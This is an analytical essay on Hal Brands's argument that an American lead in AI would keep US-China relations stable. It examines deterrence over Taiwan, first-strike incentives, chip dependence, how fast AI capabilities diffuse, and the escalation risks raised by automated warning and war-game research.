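# Hal Brands on AI, deterrence and crisis stability between the US and China

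## Who is Hal Brands, and what does deterrence over Taiwan depend on?

Hal Brands is an American historian who writes about US strategy and great-power rivalry. He holds the Henry A. Kissinger chair of global affairs at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, and writes a column for Bloomberg Opinion. In 2015 and 2016 he worked in the Pentagon as special assistant to the secretary of defense for strategic planning. His books include *The Twilight Struggle* (2022), on the lessons of the Cold War; *Danger Zone* (2022), written with the political scientist Michael Beckley, on the risk of war with China; and *The Eurasian Century* (2025). He also edited the collection *Geopolitics of AI*, which Johns Hopkins University Press published in July 2026. Brands argues that an American advantage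 in AI will keep relations with China stable as the technology advances.

Any such claim has to hold for Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about twenty million people that China regards as its own territory. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island and has long left open whether it would. Brands wrote about a possible war there well before he wrote about AI, and AI plays almost no part in that earlier work.

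### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Sisson (2022), in *Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial*, describes two kinds. Deterrence by denial convinces China that it would lose, for example because mines and antiship missiles could sink its invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Deterrence by punishment convinces China that the harm to it would outweigh the gains even if it won, for instance because the United States and its allies would cut off Chinese trade. Sisson opposes denial, arguing that American interests in Taiwan do not justify its costs and risks. Brands favors denial and wants punishment held in reserve.

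A threat also has to be believable, and for that Brands cares more about weapons than promises. In an interview with Crane (2022), *Hal Brands On Navigating America's “Danger Zone” With China*, Brands called the question of a formal defense treaty somewhat beside the point. Brands worried that within three or four years the United States would lack the forces to honor a commitment to Taiwan, whether or not Beijing believed in it.

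Crisis stability is a narrower idea. It exists when neither side in a tense confrontation sees a gain in attacking first. Suppose both countries are on alert over Taiwan and most American aircraft in the region sit on a few large bases in Okinawa and Guam, where Chinese missiles could destroy many of them on the ground. A Chinese commander then does better by firing before the planes scatter, and an American commander who knows this has a reason to move early too, even if neither wanted a war. The military gain from shooting first is called a first-strike advantage, and an attack made because the enemy seems about to strike is called a pre-emptive attack.

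Between nuclear powers, the main protection against this is second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Strategic stability is the broader condition in which neither power has strong reasons to start a war or race for a decisive edge.

A first-mover advantage is the gain from developing or adopting a technology before a rival does. The Pentagon's Replicator program aims to build large numbers of small, cheap drones. If the United States had thousands of them around Taiwan years before China could counter them, it would have a first-mover advantage without having attacked, and an invasion would look less attractive. But a rival that expects such a lead may launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. Brands's best-known argument about China concerns a similar kind of attack.

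### A power that fears its best years are over

In *Danger Zone*, Brands and Beckley sketch a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025. Publishers Weekly's review summarizes their view of it as a gamble by leaders who fear that their country is about to decline. This is the opposite of a common picture, in which a rising China attacks out of confidence.

Brands argues that almost all conditions favored China for thirty years after 1978: it had market reforms, a favorable population structure, an increasingly technocratic political system, enough natural resources, and rich democracies that welcomed and aided its rise. He argues that every one of these has since reversed. The population is heading for one of the worst peacetime collapses in history, reform stalled a decade or more ago, the political system has become more brittle, and the democracies have turned hostile. Official statistics put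 growth before the pandemic at about 6 percent a year, but Brands thought the true figure might be between 2 and 4 percent, with much of that coming from capital pushed into unproductive sectors.

But China's military buildup has not slowed with its economy. So for some years China has both a growing ability to coerce others and worsening prospects, a combination Brands thinks is dangerous. His evidence is Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second, which had large ambitions and became reckless when they thought time was running out. "The greatest geopolitical catastrophes occur at the intersection of ambition and desperation," Brands and Beckley write in *Danger Zone*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews.

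Brands thinks Xi Jinping wants Taiwan sooner rather than later and that the years up to 2030 offer him his best military chance. Many of the American and allied programs meant to remove that opportunity will deliver little before the end of the decade or the early 2030s. The fear is that Xi will accept more risk while the chance lasts. This is a motive for choosing war deliberately, over years, and it could exist even if crisis stability were perfect and no general on either side saw any gain in firing first.

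The book's scenario places an invasion in 2025, and none happened that year. That does not refute the thesis, because the period of danger runs to the end of the decade. But the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Germany and Japan both went to war, so they cannot show how often a slowing power adjusts peacefully. The Soviet Union, for example, stagnated in the 1980s and did not attack the West.

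Chinese leaders' beliefs pose a more serious difficulty. According to UnHerd's *Can Trump make Taiwan safe again* (2025), Beijing has long thought that the United States and the wider West are in terminal decline, and that it can wait because time is on its side. A failed invasion could also devastate China's economy, discredit the Communist Party and end Xi's rule. A government that sees things this way has no reason to hurry, regardless of how fast its economy is growing.

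Brands has a good answer to the part about cost. When Crane raised the risk of economic ruin, Brands agreed that a long war could be catastrophic for China, but said that no one could have predicted either world war or Russia's invasion of Ukraine from economic self-interest. Xi had already put political control ahead of growth in his crackdown on technology companies. The part about time is harder to answer, because Brands's evidence in the interview is mostly about China's real prospects, and a government can be in decline without knowing it.

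Crane also asked whether American preparations might provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Brands replied that leaving a weakness unaddressed can be just as provocative, and that the United States founded NATO and rearmed West Germany knowing that both would antagonize Moscow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in the Taiwan Strait* (2023) argues that the risk of failure and the enormous losses a war would bring already deter China strongly, and that Washington can do little to strengthen the effect. But it also argues that Chinese leaders would attack anyway if they decided that force was the only way left to get Taiwan, so Washington should sustain their belief that peaceful unification is possible. If that is right, more missiles would do less to prevent an attack than Brands expects, and what American officials say about Taiwan's future status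 would matter more.

### Why the war would be long

In *Washington Is Preparing for the Wrong War With China*, published eight months before the book, Brands and Beckley (2021) argued that the US and China were both planning for a short war, but that a war between them would be long. They repeated the argument in a chapter of AEI's *Defending Taiwan*, which Fox News reported on in June 2022.

The war they describe opens with a surprise missile attack on Taiwan's defenses and on the American forces concentrated at a few large bases. China launches cyberattacks and strikes satellites at the same time, and landings follow soon after. If the assault failed, Xi could not admit defeat without endangering his rule, so China would try a second and a third time. If it succeeded, the American public would not accept the result after an attack like Pearl Harbor, and Washington could bring in ships and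 submarines from other parts of the world. Both countries could keep fighting, and as losses mounted, each would want more from a peace settlement to justify them.

A long war also creates more opportunities for nuclear use. The losing side might fire low-yield warheads to turn the battle. Either side might use a few to break a stalemate, and Brands and Beckley observe that whichever did so first might gain a major advantage. An incentive to strike first is most dangerous when the weapons are nuclear. The war could also escalate inadvertently if one side deliberately did something without knowing that it crossed a line for the other. For example, the United States might sink Chinese missile submarines to limit Beijing's options, while also striking land-based missiles and communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Chinese leaders could conclude that they were losing their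 second-strike capability and use their nuclear weapons before they were destroyed.

Their advice is based on how long they expect a war to last. China is less likely to start a fight if it expects to be outgunned months later, so the United States and Taiwan should stockpile munitions and prepare to make more. Taiwan needs shelters, fuel, food and medical supplies to outlast a blockade. The United States should be able to blockade Chinese commerce in return, sink Chinese warships anywhere in the western Pacific, and threaten Chinese ports and fleets with tactical nuclear weapons to deter Beijing from using its own first. Washington should also decide in advance to accept a modest peace in which China stops attacking and Taiwan pledges not to seek formal independence.

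The means of punishment that make a long war look unbearable to Beijing before it starts could also make the war more violent once it has begun. Some of them threaten forces that China would feel pressure to use early. The essay acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it.

### What denial costs

In *Dilemmas of Deterrence* (March 2024), Brands and Cooper examine how denial would work in practice. Twenty-five years earlier, China could barely find an American aircraft carrier near its coast. By the time they wrote, according to Pentagon figures they cite, it had roughly 1,000 ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometers and another 500 that could reach up to 5,500. The United States was therefore copying China's approach. Small, scattered units with antiship missiles and cheap drones would make the western Pacific too dangerous for an invader, who has to move an army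 across open water and keep it supplied.

Brands and Cooper support the change but spend most of the paper on its drawbacks. The hardest part is deciding where to put the forces. Forces along the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, invite a crippling first strike. Forces farther back are safer, but China might take Taiwan before they arrived. Brands and Cooper propose dividing them. Mobile units near Taiwan would blunt the attack and ensure that China could not use force without killing Americans, while bombers and other long-range forces would do most of the striking from a distance. They acknowledge that the forward units might suffer "ghastly losses."

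Dispersing aircraft gives Chinese missiles less to hit, which lowers the reward for striking first, but it also makes the aircraft harder to supply with fuel and weapons and so less able to stop an invasion. A capability deters Beijing only if Beijing knows about it, yet revealing American access to Chinese military networks would let China cut off that access. Unveiling a weapon during a crisis could come after Chinese leaders had already decided, or could raise the tension further.

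By late 2024 Brands had become gloomier about the military balance. In AEI's *Our Prewar Era*, an essay that draws on *The Eurasian Century*, Brands wrote that the United States might still win a single war in the western Pacific, with horrifying losses, but could well lose it, and that two major wars at once would most likely overwhelm it. American forces would soon run short of long-range missiles and interceptors. Brands cited an estimate by Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that China was acquiring weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. Brands also feared that crises in Europe, the Middle East and Asia could merge, as regional wars did in the 1930s and early 1940s, and called for a much larger defense budget. The most aggressive proposals Brands cited would raise it from slightly over 3 percent of GDP to 5 percent.

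That essay leaves out Brands's earlier fear that China is peaking, and its argument is hard to reconcile with that fear. Brands now expected China to be America's nuclear peer by the 2030s and thought that, a few years on, the United States might be unable to deter it even by pulling back from other regions. If so, Beijing's military window is not obviously closing, and Xi has less reason to gamble before 2030. Brands recommends rapid rearmament either way, but the United States would need a deterrent that lasts for decades if China can wait, and whatever is ready now if China is in a hurry.

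### The military balance and how a crisis could begin

Recent assessments of the military balance are still pessimistic. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, a March 2026 policy brief, notes that American dominance in the strait was largely assured when Washington adopted its ambiguous policy on Taiwan in 1979. China's buildup has since shifted the balance in Beijing's favor and greatly increased the losses the United States would suffer in any intervention. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* finds that the United States has too few aerial and undersea drones, long-range missiles and air defenses for a protracted war, and estimates that the United States and Taiwan need to produce hundreds of thousands of small, expendable systems. China still has the harder military task if it wants to occupy the island, but it needs much less military power to put pressure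 on Taiwan.

A crisis over Taiwan could begin with a blockade or a quarantine instead of an invasion. In a blockade, the Chinese navy would close Taiwan's ports to shipping by force. In a quarantine, the coast guard would claim a right to inspect ships or turn them back, and Beijing would call it law enforcement. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks that this kind of pressure short of war is the greater danger and that the United States is preparing for the wrong crisis. His book *The Real Threat to Taiwan* (2026) opens with a scenario in which dozens of Chinese coast guard vessels appear one morning and begin "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships bound for Taiwan's main ports.

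A quarantine would sidestep much of what Brands wants to build. Antiship missiles on a small island are useful against an invasion fleet but poorly suited to stopping customs inspections. China would not have fired on anyone, so a government that wanted to break the quarantine might have to use force first and take the blame for it. Brands and Cooper concede much of this. They call invasion the most dangerous contingency but perhaps not the most likely, and they ask how far a stronger denial posture would push China toward coercion instead. They leave that trade-off for the Pentagon to manage, while Freymann would plan for the quarantine first.

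The two dangers may also be hard to tell apart. Brookings (2026) says China's daily pressure is meant to convince the Taiwanese that unification is inevitable, so that a future government agrees to political talks. The military exercises that form part of this pressure also reduce the warning time before an attack. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has said that they are close to the point where a drill could conceal preparations for a real attack. American commanders might then have to decide whether to scatter their aircraft before they knew whether they were watching an exercise, a quarantine or the start of an invasion. Beijing could read that step as preparation for war.

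## Why does Brands think a US lead in AI would keep the peace?

Brands thinks the country that leads in AI will do the most to shape the international order, and that this order will be more stable if that country is the United States. This argument is much broader than the one he makes about Taiwan, where he calls for missiles, munitions and a larger defense budget. He made the AI argument in *Geopolitics of AI*, for which he wrote the introduction and the final chapter, "Seeking Stability in the Age of AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks.

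### The argument in seven steps

Brands also set out parts of the argument in a Bloomberg column in August 2025 and on an AEI podcast that November. Together with the book, they give this chain of reasoning:

1. "Technological revolutions make geopolitical revolutions." Brands opens the book with this line, which Amer Alnajar quotes in a review for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The introduction to *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) traces the pattern from industrialization through nuclear weapons to the digital era.
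2. Countries that lead in the main technologies of a period usually write its rules, as Brands (2025) argued in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*. His examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth.
3. AI could be such a technology. Brands told the podcast's host, James Pethokoukis, that AI might raise productivity across a whole economy and had military uses, though much of its value was still unproven.
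4. Other countries will pursue AI even if the United States holds back.
5. A Chinese-led order would be worse for democracy and would bring more territorial aggression of the kind seen in Ukraine and the South China Sea.
6. Ideas about stability that strategists inherited from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps," so Washington cannot rely on them.
7. Therefore "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage."

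Most of this explains why Americans should want to lead, not why a lead would prevent a war. A lead would do that only if Chinese leaders believed that American AI would make them lose the war, and that they would do better to wait than to attack before the lead grew.

Brands could take the British example as a sign that peace depended on Britain's industrial lead. Europe avoided a general war for most of the century in which British industry led the world, and war came after Germany had overtaken Britain in steel. But the example also shows that a lead can be lost, which would put at risk any peace that depended on it.

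### What kind of lead, and how large

Brands told Pethokoukis that he was not competent to judge whether AGI is feasible, but his case does not depend on one dramatic breakthrough. He described at least two races, one to build AGI and another to put AI to productive use at scale in the economy and the defense industry. He thought the United States was doing well at inventing AI but was less sure about its progress in applying it.

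The August 2025 Bloomberg column gives the same mixed picture. At the time, American officials put the US lead at up to two years, and American companies had the best models and chips. China was better at putting AI to use. It was installing robots in its factories on a large scale, and its government could direct private companies more easily than Washington could. Its companies also excelled at open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and this helped them win users abroad.

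Brands did not say in either place how large the lead must be. The time it takes to equip an armed force gives a rough measure. He thought the United States probably could not build enough drones for an immediate war, but was more optimistic about a war three or four years away. If a Chinese company needed six months to match a new American model, China's military could have comparable software long before the Pentagon had bought the drones to run the original. A lead of a few months in models would do little to deter Beijing unless the United States also had more chips, more factories or better-trained units. Those advantages take longer to copy, and Chinese planners can see some of them.

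Brands gave Pethokoukis two examples of how the lead would work in a war. AI could give commanders in the western Pacific a clearer picture of their surroundings, and it could combine many small weapons into a lethal swarm in the Taiwan Strait. Both would deter by denial and fit easily with his older proposals for defending Taiwan, though he did not make that connection in the interview.

A president also has to be willing to use these weapons. Brands said Trump certainly wants the United States to be the AI superpower, but doubted that he takes much interest in Taiwan or the military balance. He described Trump as looking for a deal with China. Chinese leaders could be impressed by American AI and still think the United States would stay out of a war.

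### What AI adds to the defense of Taiwan

An invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometers of water at the strait's narrowest point. Small drones could attack it in large numbers, but operators cannot steer hundreds of them by hand, and China would try to jam their radio links. Drones that can navigate, recognize ships and divide up targets by themselves would avoid both problems. Many would miss or be easy to shoot down, but each warship carries a limited number of interceptors, so even a cheap drone that gets shot down helps by using one up.

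This works only with a great many drones. Brands told Pethokoukis that American industry is good at making large, expensive drones, which the Pentagon buys a few dozen at a time, but much less good at making cheap ones, which a war might use up at a rate of 20,000 a month. That rate, 240,000 a year, is consistent with the CSIS estimate of what the United States and Taiwan need. Brands thinks the United States can reach this scale only with help from friendly countries, especially Ukraine.

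Three to four years from that interview is late 2028 to late 2029, near the end of the period in which Brands fears Xi will gamble on an invasion. An AI-based defense might therefore arrive just as the danger he describes is passing.

The Pentagon could have access to the world's best AI models and still be slow to get them to the units that need them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks between the White House's call to adopt AI aggressively and its wide use in the military. Brands seems to see a gap here too, since he published a column on October 20, 2026 titled "The Pentagon Needs More Than Killer Drones."

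AI also helps with intelligence and targeting. Software can sort through satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages far faster than analysts can, which might give earlier warning that an exercise was turning into an attack. It can also send a ship's position to a missile battery before the ship has moved far. But China can use the same methods, and it may gain more from them, because a large Chinese fleet in a narrow strait is easy to find even without AI. The scattered missile units that Brands and Cooper want near Taiwan survive by being hard to find, so better Chinese image analysis would put them in more danger.

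American submarines are better placed, because they should still be able to hide and to sink an invasion fleet. According to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), physics still limits detection underwater, so AI has not made the seas transparent. This helps denial, but it doesn't depend on an American lead in AI.

None of this helps much against a quarantine. AI could track every Chinese coast guard vessel around the island and predict which merchant ships they would stop, but the decision to use force first would be just as hard.

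### Taiwan's chips

The American lead also depends on Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that American companies design for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that a war in the strait would threaten the future of the American AI industry. Brands therefore wants to base stability on an advantage that comes partly from factories within range of Chinese missiles. In his introduction, he treats chip plants and data centers as part of a new strategic geography, and his column of October 13, 2026 is titled "AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry."

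Losing Taiwan would do more harm to the United States because of the island's chip factories. That should make an American threat to intervene more believable, even from a president with little interest in the island for its own sake. The effect will weaken if the United States makes enough advanced chips at home.

China would probably gain little by capturing the factories, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise, and the fighting could wreck them. But it could benefit if the United States lost access to them. American export controls already keep China from buying the best AI chips, so a shutdown at TSMC would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. Brands wants those controls tightened, which would leave China with even less to lose if the factories stopped.

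The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that Washington use US dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for keeping the island stable, both at home and to Beijing. That case would be easier to make if China had a larger stake in what Taiwan's chip factories produce. China still has some stake, because its industry needs many kinds of chips and a war would disrupt nearly all of its trade.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, the historian Niall Ferguson and the researcher Lisa Klaassen also think the chips raise the risk of war. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, they argued that TSMC remains irreplaceable and that conflict is still possible. But chips are unlikely to be Beijing's main motive. It had claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and would presumably keep claiming it if the company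 moved to Arizona.

### Can the lead last?

The strongest challenge to Brands is in his own book. Mark Leonard, who directs the European Council on Foreign Relations, writes in the chapter before Brands's last one that "AI will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage." A commodity is something buyers can get at much the same quality from many sellers, like steel or electricity. If AI becomes one, it will matter much less which country built the best model first. Alnajar explains what this would mean for Brands's argument: "If the lead cannot be held, the bedrock dissolves."

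Alnajar also finds an inconsistency. In his final chapter, Brands says that first movers are "eventually overtaken," but he applies this to the leads of America's rivals and not to his own claim about American advantage. His introduction mentions Leonard only for a scenario in which US alliances break up, and omits the point about commodities. The criticism is fair, because if leads do not last, Brands has to explain why the American one would, or why a temporary one is enough.

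Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the book's chapter on first-mover advantage. He has long distinguished between inventing a military technology and adopting it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of it. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argued that a new way of fighting spreads slowly when it costs a great deal or forces a military to reorganize. In a 2018 article on AI, he added that technology from commercial companies would probably spread quickly to militaries around the world, making first-mover advantages harder to keep.

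So far, AI models have spread quickly. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs observes in *The Great AI Game* that open models have consistently come close to the best ones within months. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Elbaum (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can use distillation to copy capabilities from the public models on which Pentagon systems rely, without breaking into those systems. The best Chinese open models are now some months behind the best public American ones, well under the two years that officials gave in 2025 as the upper limit for the gap. But American companies have stronger models that they have not released, which outsiders cannot distill because they cannot query them.

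Chips are harder to copy. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, argues that export controls have been very successful, and that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Brands points out in his Bloomberg column that even Chinese companies admit the controls have slowed them. He accused Trump of giving away this advantage by shelving plans to strengthen the controls while pursuing a trade deal, and by letting Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China in return for a cut of the sales. By November 2025 he was slightly less worried, because Trump had backed away from the boldest proposals to loosen the controls.

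In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that nobody knows whether AI breakthroughs will build on one another and be hard to replicate. They write that people who put frontier research first assume they will, while those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Brands's thesis needs the first assumption to be at least partly true.

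Brands has a good reply to Leonard, based on his own distinction between inventing AI and applying it. Two countries can have the same model and very different militaries. A country with more chips can run many more copies, and one with more drones and better-trained crews can do more with each copy. On this view, the United States needs to keep renewing its advantage, but it doesn't need a secret that China never learns. If models became a commodity, the contest would only move to chips, factories and military organization.

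But this reply depends on areas where China is strong. Brands himself credits China with an edge in applying AI, and he says the United States can match its scale only together with allies, whom he worries Trump is treating too harshly. Chinese developers are already competing on measures other than the best model, partly because of industry constraints, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The reply answers Leonard, but it implies that the United States has yet to build an advantage in the areas that matter most for Taiwan.

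Brands could also say that the lead only has to be temporary. If China's power is peaking, as he and Beckley argue, an American advantage that lasted into the early 2030s might get both countries past the worst of the danger. But the chapter's claim is about the whole AGI era, not just one dangerous decade.

### Acting before the lead changes

A changing lead could also give one side a reason to act early. If China expects to catch up, it can wait, but Americans may feel that they should settle matters while they are still ahead. If the American lead is growing, Beijing has more reason to act early.

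The second case is more worrying for Brands because his policy aims for it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes a scenario in which Chinese planners believe the United States is about to build AI far beyond human ability. They would have to choose between permanent subordination and a preventive attack, perhaps a limited strike or a cyberattack on American data centers. The attack could also come elsewhere. A China cornered by American technology controls will look for leverage, potentially including in the Taiwan Strait, according to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*.

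Brands's own theory, which he and Beckley set out in their book *Danger Zone*, is that fear of decline drives countries like China to war. A widening American lead in AI would add to that fear. The title of his November 16, 2026, column, "How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone," repeats the book's name.

The early Cold War offers some reassurance about American behavior. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman refused. The Soviet Union did not start a war to stop the American program either. But the American advantage, then at its largest, did not keep Stalin from applying pressure by blockading West Berlin in 1948, although it may have kept him from attacking the aircraft that supplied the city. The blockade was more like the quarantine that Freymann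 fears for Taiwan than like an invasion.

Brands can answer the warning about a preventive attack with his view that AI gives its owner a gradual advantage. If he is right, China never faces a last moment at which it must act or submit. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the opposite view, that the race is winner-takes-all and that more chips and bigger models will only bring the crash sooner. Brands's answer also weakens his own case, because a more gradual advantage frightens Beijing less and so is less able to keep the peace.

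The solution may be to focus less on the size of the US lead than on what it threatens. Thousands of drones that can sink landing ships threaten an invasion and very little else. An AI system that could disable China's nuclear forces would threaten the survival of its government and give Beijing far more reason to act before the system was ready.

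## Does AI-aided warfare give either side a reason to strike first or escalate?

In his Bloomberg column and his podcast interview, Brands says little about whether AI would make either side quicker to use force. In the introduction to *Geopolitics of AI*, he gives examples from early 2026 of AI speeding up targeting, cyber operations and intelligence work, but these concern how forces fight once a war is under way. He and Beckley warned in 2021 that a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear, but their warning did not involve AI. The evidence on whether an American lead in AI would calm a crisis comes from other people, and some of it is in Brands's own book.

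### When waiting becomes the worse bet

A simple example, which does not come from Brands, illustrates when a government would prefer to strike first. Suppose it scores peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering the enemy's first strike at −100. If it waits and thinks the chance of an enemy attack is p, its expected score is −100 × p, so striking first is better once p exceeds 60 percent. This threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from suffering a first strike.

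AI could raise or lower this threshold. If it makes a first strike so effective that the attacker loses only 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A government that saw a 40 percent chance of attack would have waited before but would now strike. If AI instead better protects the defender, so that a country loses 75 when struck first and still loses 60 when it strikes first, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and the same government has much more reason to wait.

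Each side's fear also increases the other's. If Beijing learns that the American threshold has dropped to 30 percent, it has to raise its estimate of how likely an American attack is, which brings it closer to firing. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack during the Cold War.

Brands's theory of a peaking China changes the numbers again, because a government that expects to decline scores peace below 0. If it scores peace at −20 and the other original figures stay the same, its threshold falls from 60 percent to 50. An American lead that made peace look worse to Beijing would lower the threshold further, even if American forces became no better at striking first. Brands doesn't make this connection himself.

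### Less time to check a warning

Officers usually guard against false alarms by taking time to check them. Suppose Chinese officers put the chance of an American attack at 5 percent before an alarm goes off. Their system detects 90 percent of real attacks, but it also goes off 10 percent of the time when there is no attack. Because an attack was unlikely to begin with, the alarm raises the chance of a real one only to about 32 percent. That is well below the original 60 percent threshold but just above the 30 percent threshold of a country with a very effective first strike, so without time to check, the officers might start a war over a false alarm. If they can consult a second, independent sensor of the same quality and it shows nothing, the figure falls back to 5 percent.

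In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to show how automation could remove this human check. Oko did not use machine learning. A modern system that did would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. A military that trusted such a system completely might cut the number of watch officers, or keep them and find that they no longer questioned its warnings.

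Fast conventional fighting could have a similar effect. Leaders who expect to lose within hours may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles before incoming ones land, or may give lower-ranking commanders advance authority to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition.

But Horowitz points out that AI can also give leaders more time to decide what a launch means, if software recognizes it sooner. He also doubts that militaries would rush to automate early warning, since they want systems that work and leaders want to control any escalation themselves. He thinks there is too little evidence to say which effect will be stronger.

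The United States is safer when Chinese officers get few false alarms and have time to check those they do get, so it gains nothing if China's warning system is worse than its own. This fits poorly with Brands's argument about advantage.

### A more effective opening blow

Many military targets survive by moving or hiding. AI could help an attacker find them, including scattered American missile units and Chinese launchers and command posts.

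Cheap drones could raise or lower the threshold. The ones Brands wants for Taiwan make a poor target when spread over many sites, so they resemble the hardened defender in the example. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and destroyed long-range bombers on their airfields. The same kind of weapon can be very effective in a first strike against an enemy that has not dispersed its aircraft.

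A disarming nuclear strike is much harder. China carries some of its nuclear missiles on trucks, and Horowitz explains that drones and image-recognition software might track them almost continuously. But the attacker would have to track all of the trucks at once, send their positions to its forces and hit them before they moved, while China tried to hide them. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only about a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average five would survive to retaliate. More missiles would survive on submarines, which physics still makes hard to find.

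AI might also help the side that is hiding. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may make military deception more effective and so work as a "fog of war machine." In Brands's book, Sarah Kreps's chapter covers a related theme, command and the limits of military advantage, and Lawrence Freedman's covers AI and the new fog of war. If the side with better AI still can't see the battlefield clearly, a first strike remains risky, which is good for crisis stability. But the same uncertainty would reduce the advantage on which Brands wants to base the peace.

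Leaders' beliefs about a first strike matter as much as whether it would work. Horowitz argues that countries highly confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. They don't need to automate a launch if they know that enough of their weapons will survive. Countries that feel vulnerable are more tempted by speed, even if this makes their systems less reliable.

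Brands counts China's nuclear buildup as a loss for the United States, and it may weaken American deterrence over Taiwan. Horowitz's argument implies that the buildup could also make Beijing calmer in a crisis. An American AI lead that seemed to threaten Chinese launchers would have the opposite effect. Washington might struggle to reassure Beijing, because governments keep such capabilities secret and Chinese planners could not easily check whether the threat was real.

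### Misreading by machines and people

Governments misread each other even without AI. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Dispersing aircraft from Okinawa is open to the same misreading.

AI could reduce such errors. Lonergan notes that better information about an opponent's forces and intentions should help deterrence, provided that the software is reliable and its data are not badly biased. A program trained on years of Chinese exercises might detect that a new one lacked the fuel and medical supplies for an invasion. But there are no past invasions of Taiwan to train it on, and China could fake the signs it relied on.

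People also trust machines more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz reviews, participants given a computer aid that was usually but not always right did worse on a monitoring task than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defense crews relied on the system's mistaken identifications and shot down friendly aircraft.

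Horowitz expects people to put too much faith in a new technology at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later to learn what it can do. The early overconfidence is the most dangerous stage for strategic stability. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, he and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overrate it. The remedy is training and experience, which take time. A country that hurries AI into its forces to gain or keep a lead would have less of both, and Brands's policy strengthens the temptation to hurry.

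China's political system could make the problem worse. Horowitz argues that autocrats who distrust their officers may use AI to centralize control, and that Leninist governments such as China's are especially likely to do so. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, adds that software built to serve such a leader will probably produce the answers he wants. These arguments give some support to Brands's view that AI is more dangerous in Chinese hands. But China's own AI would pose this danger whether or not the United States had better AI.

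### Fear, anger and overconfidence

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote the chapter of Brands's book that deals most directly with escalation. She draws on experiments and war games, including her own, and finds that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence," as Alnajar quotes her.

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results of one of those games, which had 580 players, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams acted as the cabinet of a country on the brink of nuclear war. Some had a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own command system was vulnerable, and others had both conditions or neither. The researchers could then compare the effect of having the weapon with the effect of fearing one.

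Vulnerable teams were more inclined to hand launch authority to subordinates or automate it, which risks an accident, but they did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The teams with the cyber weapon were more dangerous. They were told that nobody knew how widely the weapon would work or for how long, but Schneider writes that players dismissed this uncertainty because they had no other good option. They became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. The effect was strongest among players who knew little about nuclear strategy.

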